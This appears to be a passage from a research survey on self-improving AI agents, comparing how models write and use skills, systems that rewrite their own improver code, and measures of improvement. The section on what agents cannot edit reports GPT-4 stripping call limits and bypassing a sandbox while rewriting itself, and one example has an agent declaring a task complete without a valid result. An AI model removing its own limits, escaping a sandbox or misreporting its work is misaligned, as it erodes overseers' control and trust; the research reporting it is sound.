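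The results for human-written skills also bear on how long such texts should be. In SkillsBench, tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, while those with the most comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. Zhang and colleagues argue instead for long, detailed playbooks from which the model can pick out what it needs. Their view may be compatible with the SkillsBench results, because an ACE playbook is a collection of many short, specific rules rather than a single exhaustive manual. The SkillsBench comparison is also uncontrolled, since the tasks that came with long manuals may differ from the rest in other ways.

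### Separating the writer from the user

When an agent improves after a revision, the improver may have written good text, or the agent may be good at using text of any quality. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues varied the improver and the task-solving agent independently. They used seven models, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6, and three benchmarks:

- *SWE-bench Verified* has 500 real problems from Python software projects, and a solution must pass hidden tests.
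- *MCP-Atlas* has 500 requests that each take three to six calls to outside tools.
- *SkillsBench* was used in an 86-task version, with the human-written skills removed, so that the agent started with none and had only those that the improver wrote.

For an agent with base model $f$ and an improver $e$, the gain is the pass rate with the revised harness minus the pass rate with the original one:

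$$\Delta(f, e) = J(f, H_T^{(f,e)}) - J(f, H_0)$$

Here $J$ is the pass rate over all tasks, $H_0$ the starting harness and $H_T^{(f,e)}$ the harness after $T$ rounds with that pairing. Lin and colleagues summarise these gains in two ways:

$$\Delta_{\text{update}}(e) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}^*|} \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}^*} \Delta(f, e) \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{benefit}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}^*} \Delta(f, e)$$

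The first measures how well a model writes revisions. It is the average gain that improver $e$ produces across a fixed set of agents, $\mathcal{F}^*$. The second measures how well a model uses revisions. It is the largest gain that agent $f$ gets from any of a fixed set of improvers, $\mathcal{E}^*$. Both sets consist of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The table gives both measures in percentage points.

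| Model | Writing: SWE-bench | Writing: MCP-Atlas | Writing: SkillsBench | Using: SWE-bench | Using: MCP-Atlas | Using: SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
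| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | – | – | – |

The best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 points on each benchmark, and no model was best on more than one. Without any revisions, Qwen3-32B solved 3.6% of the SWE-bench problems and Opus 4.6 solved 74.2%, but as improvers they raised scores on that benchmark by similar amounts, 7.8 and 7.4 points.

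The gains from using revisions vary much more. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from a base of 20.7%, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the much stronger Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-strength models benefit most. That pattern is clear on SWE-bench, weaker on MCP-Atlas and irregular on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1 points. The measure slightly overstates every agent's gain because it takes the best of three results. For example, Haiku 4.5 has a gain of 2.4 points on SWE-bench, although two of the three improvers lowered its score.

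### Why weak models gain little

Skills often don't help weak models, even though these models fail at many tasks and so have plenty of room to improve. Lin and colleagues looked at SkillsBench trajectories to find out why, and found that weak models may never load a skill, or may load it and then not follow it. Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in 25% of its runs, compared with about 96% for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B.

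In one run, Qwen3-32B chose the right skill but put the request to load it in the same action as its analysis and plan. The environment accepts only one item per action, so it rejected the whole message and the model never received the skill's text. A less strict harness would have loaded the skill, so the 25% partly reflects the harness's design.

Even strong agents can have trouble choosing which skills to load. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents did best when their instructions told them to load the human-written skills. They did worse when they chose for themselves, and worse still when the useful skills were mixed with irrelevant ones. A library that grows over many sessions is likely to contain such a mix.

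To measure whether agents followed the skills they had loaded, Lin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each skill into a checklist and compare it with the agent's trajectory, without seeing the agent model's name. Opus 4.6 followed the skill in 76% of the runs where it had loaded one, and the weaker Qwen3-32B in 14%. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's average score for following the skill fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus 4.6's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to turn an essay into an audiobook, and the skill listed alternatives in case the first speech program failed. When the first step failed because of a missing file, the model never tried the alternatives and declared the task complete without a valid recording.

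These rates cannot explain all the results. Qwen3-235B followed its loaded skills in only 35% of runs on SkillsBench, yet it had the largest gain of any model on SWE-bench. The skills for fixing software may have been easier to follow, but Lin and colleagues did not measure this.

### What equal improvers would mean for recursion

Improvement could compound if a revised agent became the improver and wrote better revisions than its predecessor. It is unlikely to compound much this way if Opus 4.6's revisions are no more useful than those of a model that can hardly solve the tasks. Changing the improver's harness is unlikely to make more difference than replacing Qwen3-32B with Opus 4.6, although better instructions might help in ways that a better model does not.

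Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the Reflector in ACE. On FiNER, accuracy was 76.6% with GPT-OSS-120B as Reflector, 78.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 78.5% with GPT-5.1. The model's strength may have mattered so little because the Reflector could see the correct answers as well as the mistakes, which left it much less to work out. The same may apply to Lin and colleagues' improvers, which received scores and feedback from the grader.

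A ceiling effect could also make improvers look equal, since an agent that already solves nearly everything it can solve will gain little whoever writes the revisions. This probably applies to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench, where both started above 73%. It doesn't apply to Qwen3-235B, which started at 20.7% and reached 38.0% with revisions by Opus 4.6 and 39.8% with revisions by Qwen3-32B. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also had room to improve on SkillsBench, where they started at about 25% and usually followed their skills. Even there, stronger improvers had no consistent advantage. Qwen3.5-9B was the best improver for Sonnet 4.6 and the worst for Opus 4.6.

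That reversal looks like chance, which is a more serious problem than the ceiling. One task on SkillsBench is worth 1.2 points, and a pass rate near 60% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points. With gains this small, a real difference between improvers would be hard to detect. A three-point gap is also not small compared with the gains, since on MCP-Atlas revisions by Opus 4.6 brought six times the gain of those by Qwen3-235B.

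The scoring narrows the gaps further. Although the formula refers to the final harness, Lin and colleagues scored each task when the agent first met it, before that task could contribute to a revision. This prevents an agent from being tested on a task whose solution is already in its notes, but the average then includes early tasks that ran with few or no revisions. If one improver's work pulled ahead only after many rounds, as it would if gains compounded, this average would mostly hide the lead.

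The improvers all worked from the same prompt, with instructions to "prefer concise, reusable updates over task-specific patches" and to choose small changes over broad rewrites. These instructions may have held back a model capable of a larger redesign. In the one case that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 wrote skills with the same five steps for a data-processing task, and either skill raised the agent's score from 0.67 to 1. The agent had mainly been missing a filter for one type of event. A small model can evidently find and write down such a fix, which leaves a stronger model little to add.

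The improvers could edit only skills on SWE-bench and SkillsBench. On MCP-Atlas they could also edit the agent's instructions and add to its memory, and Opus 4.6 did come first, followed by Sonnet 4.6. This ranking only weakly suggests that stronger models make better use of wider permissions, because Qwen3-235B came last, behind the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The strength of the model that made the tools clearly mattered in Lou and colleagues' experiment on the forum site, where GPT-5 did much better with its own tools than with GPT-4o's. Lin and colleagues did not allow their improvers to change tools.

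## Agents that rewrite their own code and their own improvement procedure

Most of a harness is program code, so a model that can write software can rewrite it, including the part that produces the revisions, called the improver. The improver may then get better from one round to the next. Since 2023, researchers have given agents increasing control over the improver. Scores have usually risen, but they could also rise if an unchanged improver kept revising the rest of the code. The most useful experiments therefore include a control run in which the original improver makes every change.

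### An improver applied to itself

The earliest of these systems worked only on the improver. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short Python program, the seed improver. Given a piece of code and a function that scores it, this program asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The seed improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself as long as there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues scored an improver by the solutions it produces for other tasks:

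$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L))$$

Here $I$ is the improver and $L$ the language model, and each task in the set $D$ pairs a starting solution $s$ with a scoring function $u$. One round runs like this:

1. The current improver $I_{t-1}$ receives its own source code as the solution to improve, and $\hat{u}$ as the scoring function.
2. It asks the language model for rewritten versions of that code.
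3. It scores the versions by trying them out on the practice tasks.
4. It returns the best version, which becomes $I_t$ and carries out the next round.

The practice task was learning parity with noise. Each string of ten bits has a label that depends on whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and a program must predict the labels of new strings. While rewriting the improver, the model saw only a template with placeholders, so it could not build a parity solver into the improver.

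The outcome depended on the model. With GPT-4, the average score on new parity problems was higher after one to three rounds than at the start. With GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, it fell. Only 12% of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more, even though GPT-3.5's seed improver scored 65% and GPT-4's scored 61%. GPT-3.5 often implemented reasonable ideas badly. Some of its changes, such as replacing strings in random lines of code, did little harm to a short parity solution but damaged the longer improver, which then had to write the next version. Weak and strong models wrote about equally useful skills in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but those skills were pages of advice, which are easier to write than a search program that has to run correctly.

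GPT-4 came up with several standard search methods, including genetic algorithms and beam search, which keeps a few of the best versions and tries to improve each. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, unchanged, on five new tasks. It beat the seed improver on all five. The gain was largest on 3SAT, a logic puzzle, where the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, and smallest on an assignment problem, where it rose from 20.6% to 22.1%.

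These tests show that the final improver was better than the seed at improving other programs. Zelikman and colleagues point out that such an improver may not be better at improving itself. They also do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same.

### One agent that does both jobs

STOP solved small algorithmic puzzles. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent called SICA that handles ordinary software tasks and also edits the codebase it runs on. A better tool for editing files should then help with both jobs. SICA ran for 15 rounds, each with these steps:

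1. The newest agent works through a set of benchmark tasks, and the software saves its code and results in an archive.
2. A formula gives each agent in the archive a utility. Half of it is the benchmark score, and the rest rewards low cost and speed in equal parts. Running out of time on a task halves the utility for that task.
3. The agent with the highest utility looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code. The result is the next agent.

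The starting agent could already open, close and overwrite files, run commands, and pass work to three sub-agents for coding, problem-solving and reasoning. An overseer, which is a separate call to a language model, checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or had strayed from the task. The agent could edit all of this. Most of the system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reasoning sub-agent used o3-mini.

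At first SICA could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. It soon wrote tools that edit a range of lines or apply a diff, a list of lines to remove and add. In round nine it built a tool that parses Python code to find where a function or variable is defined. On a random subset of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, its success rate rose from 17% to 47% by round nine. It then fell to 27% in round 13, peaked at 53% in round 14 and ended at 51%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, rose only from 65% to 71%. The run cost about $7,000.

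A second run, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, brought little improvement. The starting agent averaged 76%, and the main agent often just handed the question to o3-mini, which at high effort scores 87% and 79% on these two tests by itself. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of SICA's added reasoning aids interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning. Better code had helped SICA work on files, but it helped little on these questions because the base model was already doing nearly all the reasoning.

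Both results compare later agents with the first one, so they do not show whether SICA also became a better improver.

### An archive of variants

SICA always builds on its best agent so far, which can lead to a dead end if that agent's design leaves little to improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let any agent in the archive be the parent of the next one. (They are a different team from the one behind the ACE playbooks.) Their system replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests, and it keeps a growing population of agents, as in evolution. Each of its 80 rounds has five steps:

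1. The software draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

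The chance of choosing agent $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine children is about as likely to be chosen as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Weak agents therefore still get a turn. On the way to the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below that of the parent before it rose again.

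The starting agent had only a command line and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Like SICA, the agents built tools for viewing and replacing parts of files. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, which uses more computation per task.

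Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the method removed. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive: each new agent replaces the last | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Fixed improver: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent, as in SICA | 39.7 | 30.0 |
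| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

With a fixed improver, the search still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so around three fifths of the improvement needed no recursion. Letting the improver change added the other 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point gap is probably not all chance. But the table gives only one figure for each reduced version, without a range.

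The share of new agents that could still edit code reflects the improver's skill more directly. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. It was also 32.5% without the archive, even though the improver could change there too. Without an archive, an improver that damages itself while rewriting its own code still has to make the next change.

Zhang and colleagues state openly that the system assumes an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks also gets better at editing its own code. This is plausible because both are coding tasks. But only part of the improver can change, because o1 decides what to work on and its instructions stay the same. Ren and colleagues describe a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades. A clade is an agent together with its descendants.

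### Making the improver editable

Getting better at writing poems does not make an agent better at editing its own code. To extend the method beyond coding, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed the step in which o1 made the diagnosis. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that makes improvements. The meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

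The archive works much as before. In each round, the parent's improver receives the location of the code, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It chooses what to change. The child inherits any change to the improver and may later become a parent. The starting task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the reply. The starting improver has a command line and a file editor.

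Letting agents rewrite their own improvement procedure brought no clear advantage in coding. Over five runs of 80 rounds, the hyperagents' median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's had risen from 0.142 to 0.307. Zhang and colleagues call the gains comparable and stress that they did not design hyperagents specifically for coding.

They then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other kinds of task together. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robotics task, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking, but were finally tested on writing one for raising the robot's body as high as possible, which works best if the robot learns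 to jump. The table gives the median of five runs on held-out tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| The same, with its diagnosis step adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
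| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a fixed improver on both tasks. Their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, and the existing review program's score of 0.630 falls within their confidence interval. Letting the agents edit their improver therefore worked about as well as having people adapt the method to each task, and it saves people that work.

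The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement, since the starting agent failed only because its answers were not in the required format, and guessing would get about half the papers right. The median run with a fixed improver evidently never solved the format problem, so the paper-review column is weak evidence of how much better the evolved improvers were at anything other than fixing the format. The robotics column is more informative. On that task, the fixed improver achieved about half of the full system's gain, close to the three fifths in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

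The task agents changed substantially. For paper review, early versions only told the model to be rigorous, while later ones used checklists and explicit decision rules. For robotics, the agents collected notes on which variables the simulator accepts, and their reward functions no longer had compile errors.

### Carrying an improver to a new task

Zhang and colleagues also measured the improver separately from the task agent. They give an improver $M$ a starting task agent $A$ and let it produce up to $k$ new task agents, without allowing $M$ to change. Its score is the gain of the best new agent over the starting one:

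$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}^{(k)}} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ is the set of new agents. In practice, the best agent is chosen by its performance on one set of tasks, and its gain is measured on another.

They used this measure, with $k = 50$, to test whether an improver that had evolved on paper review and robotics would also be better at a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. From each of the five earlier runs, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved the most over it, giving less weight to improvements that came many generations later. To find out which part mattered, they also transferred the improver or the task agent alone and reset the other to its starting version.

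| Carried over | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows compare an earlier and a later improver with the same starting agent and the same number of attempts. Few of the studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's census make this comparison. The worst run with an evolved improver gained 0.55, while the best run with the original improver gained 0.13. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when transferred in the same way, so a long search is not enough by itself to produce the ability to improve agents.

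The evolved improvers had built ways to learn from earlier rounds, which would be useful for almost any task. One added a program that records every agent's score and calculates whether recent agents do better than older ones. Another addition was a memory for conclusions and plans. One entry recorded that generation 55 predicted paper decisions most accurately but rejected too many papers, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should combine the two. A later entry attributed a sudden drop in accuracy to an over-correction in generation 65.

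The evolved improvers' advantage shrank in longer searches where the improvers could keep changing. After 200 rounds of mathematics grading, hyperagents that started from the evolved versions reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The mathematics agents also began with a score of 0.0 because of their output format, so part of what the evolved improvers had learned may have been how to fix such problems. One other test avoided this difficulty by starting from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader written by people. An evolved improver raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain of 0.04 is much smaller than the gain of 0.62, and is probably a better guide to what such an improver can add to a well-made agent. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or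 self-accelerating improvement".

### Searching without task scores

All these systems test every new agent on tasks, which is expensive. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, a 100-round run of hyperagents used about 33 million tokens to modify the agents and another 51 million to test them. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, left out the testing. Their agents learn only from records of earlier attempts to modify themselves, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and the final code changes. The search runs like this:

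1. The starting agent modifies itself once under each of two instructions. The "capability" instruction is to find things it does badly and build tools for them. The "adaptive" instruction is to get better at changing course when something fails. The software keeps the two records and throws away the edited code.
2. Two lines of agents start from the same original code, one for each instruction. Each agent receives an editable copy of itself and the two latest records.
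3. The agent decides what to change, edits the copy and runs whatever checks it likes.
4. The copy replaces the agent, whether or not it is better at any task. The new records go to both lines.

Yang and colleagues adapted their starting agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code and tested the last agent of each line after ten generations. In one configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol modified the agents and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna solved the test tasks. In the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro modified the agents and V4 Flash solved the tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

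| Benchmark | GPT: start | GPT: capability | GPT: adaptive | DeepSeek: start | DeepSeek: capability | DeepSeek: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

The average of the two lines rose in all six comparisons. No scores guided the search, so the agents cannot have been fitted to the test tasks. The gains varied considerably. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the GPT capability agent solved ten more tasks than the starting agent, and the adaptive agent solved one more than the starting agent.

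Yang and colleagues also ran two searches guided by scores. With GPT, these cost $7.53 and $12.35, compared with $6.52 for SelfSearch. With DeepSeek, they cost between $7.90 and $8.59, compared with $4.03. All three searches produced about equally good agents. This is not very surprising, because the guided searches scored agents on only ten practice tasks, too few to show reliably which of two agents is better.

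Within five generations, both GPT lines had built tools for replacing a piece of text and viewing part of a file, much as SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine had done from similarly bare starting tools. From about the sixth generation, the GPT lines worked mainly on tools for searching the records of earlier modifications. Such tools help an agent modify itself again, so the agents were working on their own improvement procedure.

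The control runs don't establish how much the evolving improver contributed. When the original agent made every change, the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 74.6% with GPT and 83.8% with DeepSeek. With an evolving improver, it was 76.2% and 86.7%. These differences of two and three and a half tasks out of 120 are too small to establish that the evolving improver was better. Removing the records made about the same difference.

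### What the agents cannot edit

All five systems keep the base model's weights fixed. People also choose the test tasks and set the budget, and the agents do not control the procedure that decides which version continues. In SelfSearch, the newest version simply replaces the old one. Yang and colleagues also keep the loop that connects the model to its tools in separate software, which limits the model's output and spending. In the main hyperagent experiments, the improver cannot change the scoring or parent selection, although Zhang and colleagues report preliminary trials in which it could change parent selection. The separation between what the agent can change and how it is tested is less clear in SICA, because two of its four coding benchmarks are defined inside the agent's own codebase.

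STOP gave an early indication of why limits on a self-rewriting program have to be enforced from outside the program. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on model calls into the seed improver, but GPT-4 often removed them when it rewrote the program, citing "simplification". The improver also had a setting that ran new code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. In 10,000 rewrites, GPT-4 produced code that appeared to bypass the sandbox 0.42% of the time, typically with a comment about efficiency. The rate was 0.46% when GPT-4 was warned not to change the setting, a difference that could be chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents run inside sandboxes that people set up and monitor.

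Zhang and colleagues imagined that the Darwin Gödel Machine could one day rewrite the program that trains its base model. They did not try this because training a model takes a lot of computation and would have made the experiment much more complicated.

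## How improvement is measured

Most of the results so far are success rates, which show how many tasks an agent solved. They do not show whether the agent has kept what it learned earlier, whether it uses the tools and notes it saved, or whether those tools work properly. Each question needs its own measure:

| Question | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Does the agent solve more tasks? | Success during the task stream, or the final agent's success on held-out tasks |
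| Does it keep what it learned? | The change in its score on earlier kinds of task after later revisions |
| Does it use what it built? | Calls to saved tools, or the drop in score when it loses access to its saved files |
| Is what it built sound? | Hidden tests of each tool, and checks for duplicates and breakages |

### Scoring during the stream and afterwards

In stream scoring, the agent attempts each task before it can save a lesson from it, and its score is the share of tasks it solves along the way. Lin and colleagues used this method to compare strong and weak improvers. In frozen scoring, researchers stop all revisions and test the final harness on held-out tasks.

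The two methods can give different results. In an invented example, two spreadsheet agents and a control agent that never revises its harness each clean the same forty files from one supplier, ten per session. Researchers then test each agent's final harness on twenty files from other companies.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Stream total | Final harness on new files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
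| No revisions | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 21 of 40 | 10 of 20 |
| Agent A | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 29 of 40 | 11 of 20 |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 20 of 40 | 16 of 20 |

Agent A soon saved notes on the supplier's column names, which helped with that supplier's files and hardly any others. Agent B's early revisions did little, but after the fourth session it saved a script that recognises dates and currencies in any layout. This script added nothing to the stream total because the stream ended before the agent could use it. A company with only one supplier would still prefer agent A. The stream total measures the service users received, including the slow start, while the frozen score measures what the agent can do at the end.

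An agent's total score on a stream of tasks can also rise because it gets several attempts at each task. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts these retries separately from lasting changes. Later tasks in its streams may need facts, code or data from earlier ones, and each agent runs under three conditions. "Reset" clears the saved state, "Frozen" keeps it but turns off updates during the stream, and "Evolving" keeps it and allows updates. The difference between the Frozen and Evolving results shows what the updates add. Across five agent frameworks, retries rescued only a limited proportion of failed tasks, and updates did not reliably improve later work. In *AgentStream* (2026), which tested five methods with three base models, the reliability of self-revision varied with how the tasks were arranged.

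Another measure is whether an agent can solve a failed task after saving a lesson from it. This can make learning look much better than a held-out test does. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this gap when they used both measures on the same agents in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They gave each agent a stream of tasks that its base model had already failed three times. The agent could revise its saved material only after a failure, and nobody told it that it had failed or why. After each revision, it retried the failed task once. The researchers also tested copies of the agent on a fixed set of held-out tasks.

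The agents repaired some of their failures, though a retry can also succeed by luck. Their held-out scores rarely rose for long and sometimes fell, even when the stream grew to 800 simulated household tasks. Zhao and colleagues also tested keeping only the saved lessons they had verified by hand. This improved the repair rate in all five configurations, but in four the final held-out score was no better than with no lessons. The conditions were harsh, and agents that could learn from successful attempts did better on held-out tasks.

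### The Headroom-Closed Index

A gain of 0.1 is a small step for an agent that starts at 0.2, but it takes an agent that starts at 0.9 all the way to a perfect score. To put such gains on one scale, Xu and colleagues use the Headroom-Closed Index, which they take from Duan and colleagues:

$$\text{HCI} = \frac{s_a - s_b}{s_r - s_b}$$

Here $s_b$ is the average score before the revisions, $s_a$ is the average score after them on the same tasks, and $s_r$ is a reference score chosen as the target. The top of the fraction is the gain, and the bottom is the headroom, the distance from the starting score to the target. An agent that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 with a reference of 1.0 has gained 0.3 out of a headroom of 0.6, so its index is 50%.

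The index behaves oddly for agents that start near the reference. When the method AHE replayed tasks from MC, one of the six games, its score fell from 0.903 to 0.728. With a reference of 1.0, this gives

$$\frac{0.728 - 0.903}{1.0 - 0.903} = \frac{-0.175}{0.097} \approx -1.80$$

or about −180%. (Xu and colleagues print −179.4%, probably because they worked from unrounded scores.) The agent lost about a fifth of its score, but the index is huge because there was so little headroom. The same fall from a starting score of 0.5 would give −35%.

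On the harder MC tasks, AHE started at 1.000, equal to the reference, and fell to 0.600. The index divides by the headroom, which is zero here, so it is undefined. An average of the index would therefore omit this fall, the largest in the main results.

The choice of reference can change the figures just as much. Xu and colleagues' figures fit a reference of 1.0 on four of the games. Scores on Farm and Combat can exceed 1, and the figures for unseen instances of those games imply references of about 1.18 and 1.43, which are HyperAgents' final scores. HyperAgents therefore gets exactly 100% on both, but this means only that it did best among the methods trained on those games, and there may be plenty of room to improve. An agent that HyperAgents had revised on Combat scored 1.191 on Farm, which gave it an index of 109.2%. With a reference of 1.5, HyperAgents' rise on Farm from 1.048 to 1.179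 would count as 29%. If the reference is the best result in the comparison, adding a better method would lower the other methods' figures even though their agents had not changed.

*RSIGym* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the reference at a perfect score. Its RSI-Index averages the same fraction over five benchmarks. With an average, however, whether an agent improved overall can depend on the formula. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent revised its own harness towards an open-ended goal without seeing benchmark scores. Its accuracy rose from 65.2% to 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and fell from 82.0% to 77.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The plain average of these two scores rose by 1.6 points, but the headroom formula gives +23% for GPQA Diamond and −27% for SimpleQA, an average of about −2%. An index is therefore hard to interpret without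 the raw scores beside it.

### Checkpoints along the way

Process-level evaluation tests the agent at several points during the stream as well as at the end. At each checkpoint, researchers copy the agent's saved files, switch off updates and run the copy on held-out tasks. The original agent then continues from where it stopped, unaffected by the test.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, used this method to separate learning from forgetting. Their streams consist of blocks of 50 tasks of one kind, and after each block they test the agent on every kind of task in the stream. They write $A[t,k]$ for the accuracy on tasks of kind $k$ after $t$ tasks, and $B_k$ for the accuracy at the start. If the block for kind $k$ ends at $\tau_k$ and the whole stream at $T$, then

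$$P_k = A[\tau_k, k] - B_k \qquad\qquad F_k = \max(0,\; A[\tau_k, k] - A[T, k])$$

*Plasticity* is how much accuracy the agent gains during a block of tasks, and *forgetting* is how much it loses afterwards. *Interference* is the drop in accuracy on a kind of task that the agent has not reached yet.

One stream has two blocks of tasks that use the same tools. In the first, users leave out information and the agent has to ask for it. In the second, users supply everything, and the test penalises unnecessary questions. By the end of the first block, GEPA, a method that rewrites part of the system prompt, had gained 15.5 percentage points on that block's tasks. After the second block, only 2.5 points of that gain remained, which is 13 points of forgetting. The table gives averages over both kinds of task, in percentage points.

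| Method | What it revises | Gain at end of own block | Forgetting and interference | Gain at end of stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Stored memories, retrieved by similarity | 8.5 | −4.8 | 4.5 |
| GEPA | Part of the system prompt | 11.0 | −6.5 | 4.5 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, notes, skills and control code | 3.8 | −0.5 | 4.8 |

The methods would look alike if they were tested only at the end. The checkpoints show that GEPA learned the most but also lost the most of what it learned, whereas Meta-Harness learned less and kept nearly all of it. GEPA therefore needs a way to protect old instructions, while Meta-Harness needs to learn more from each block.

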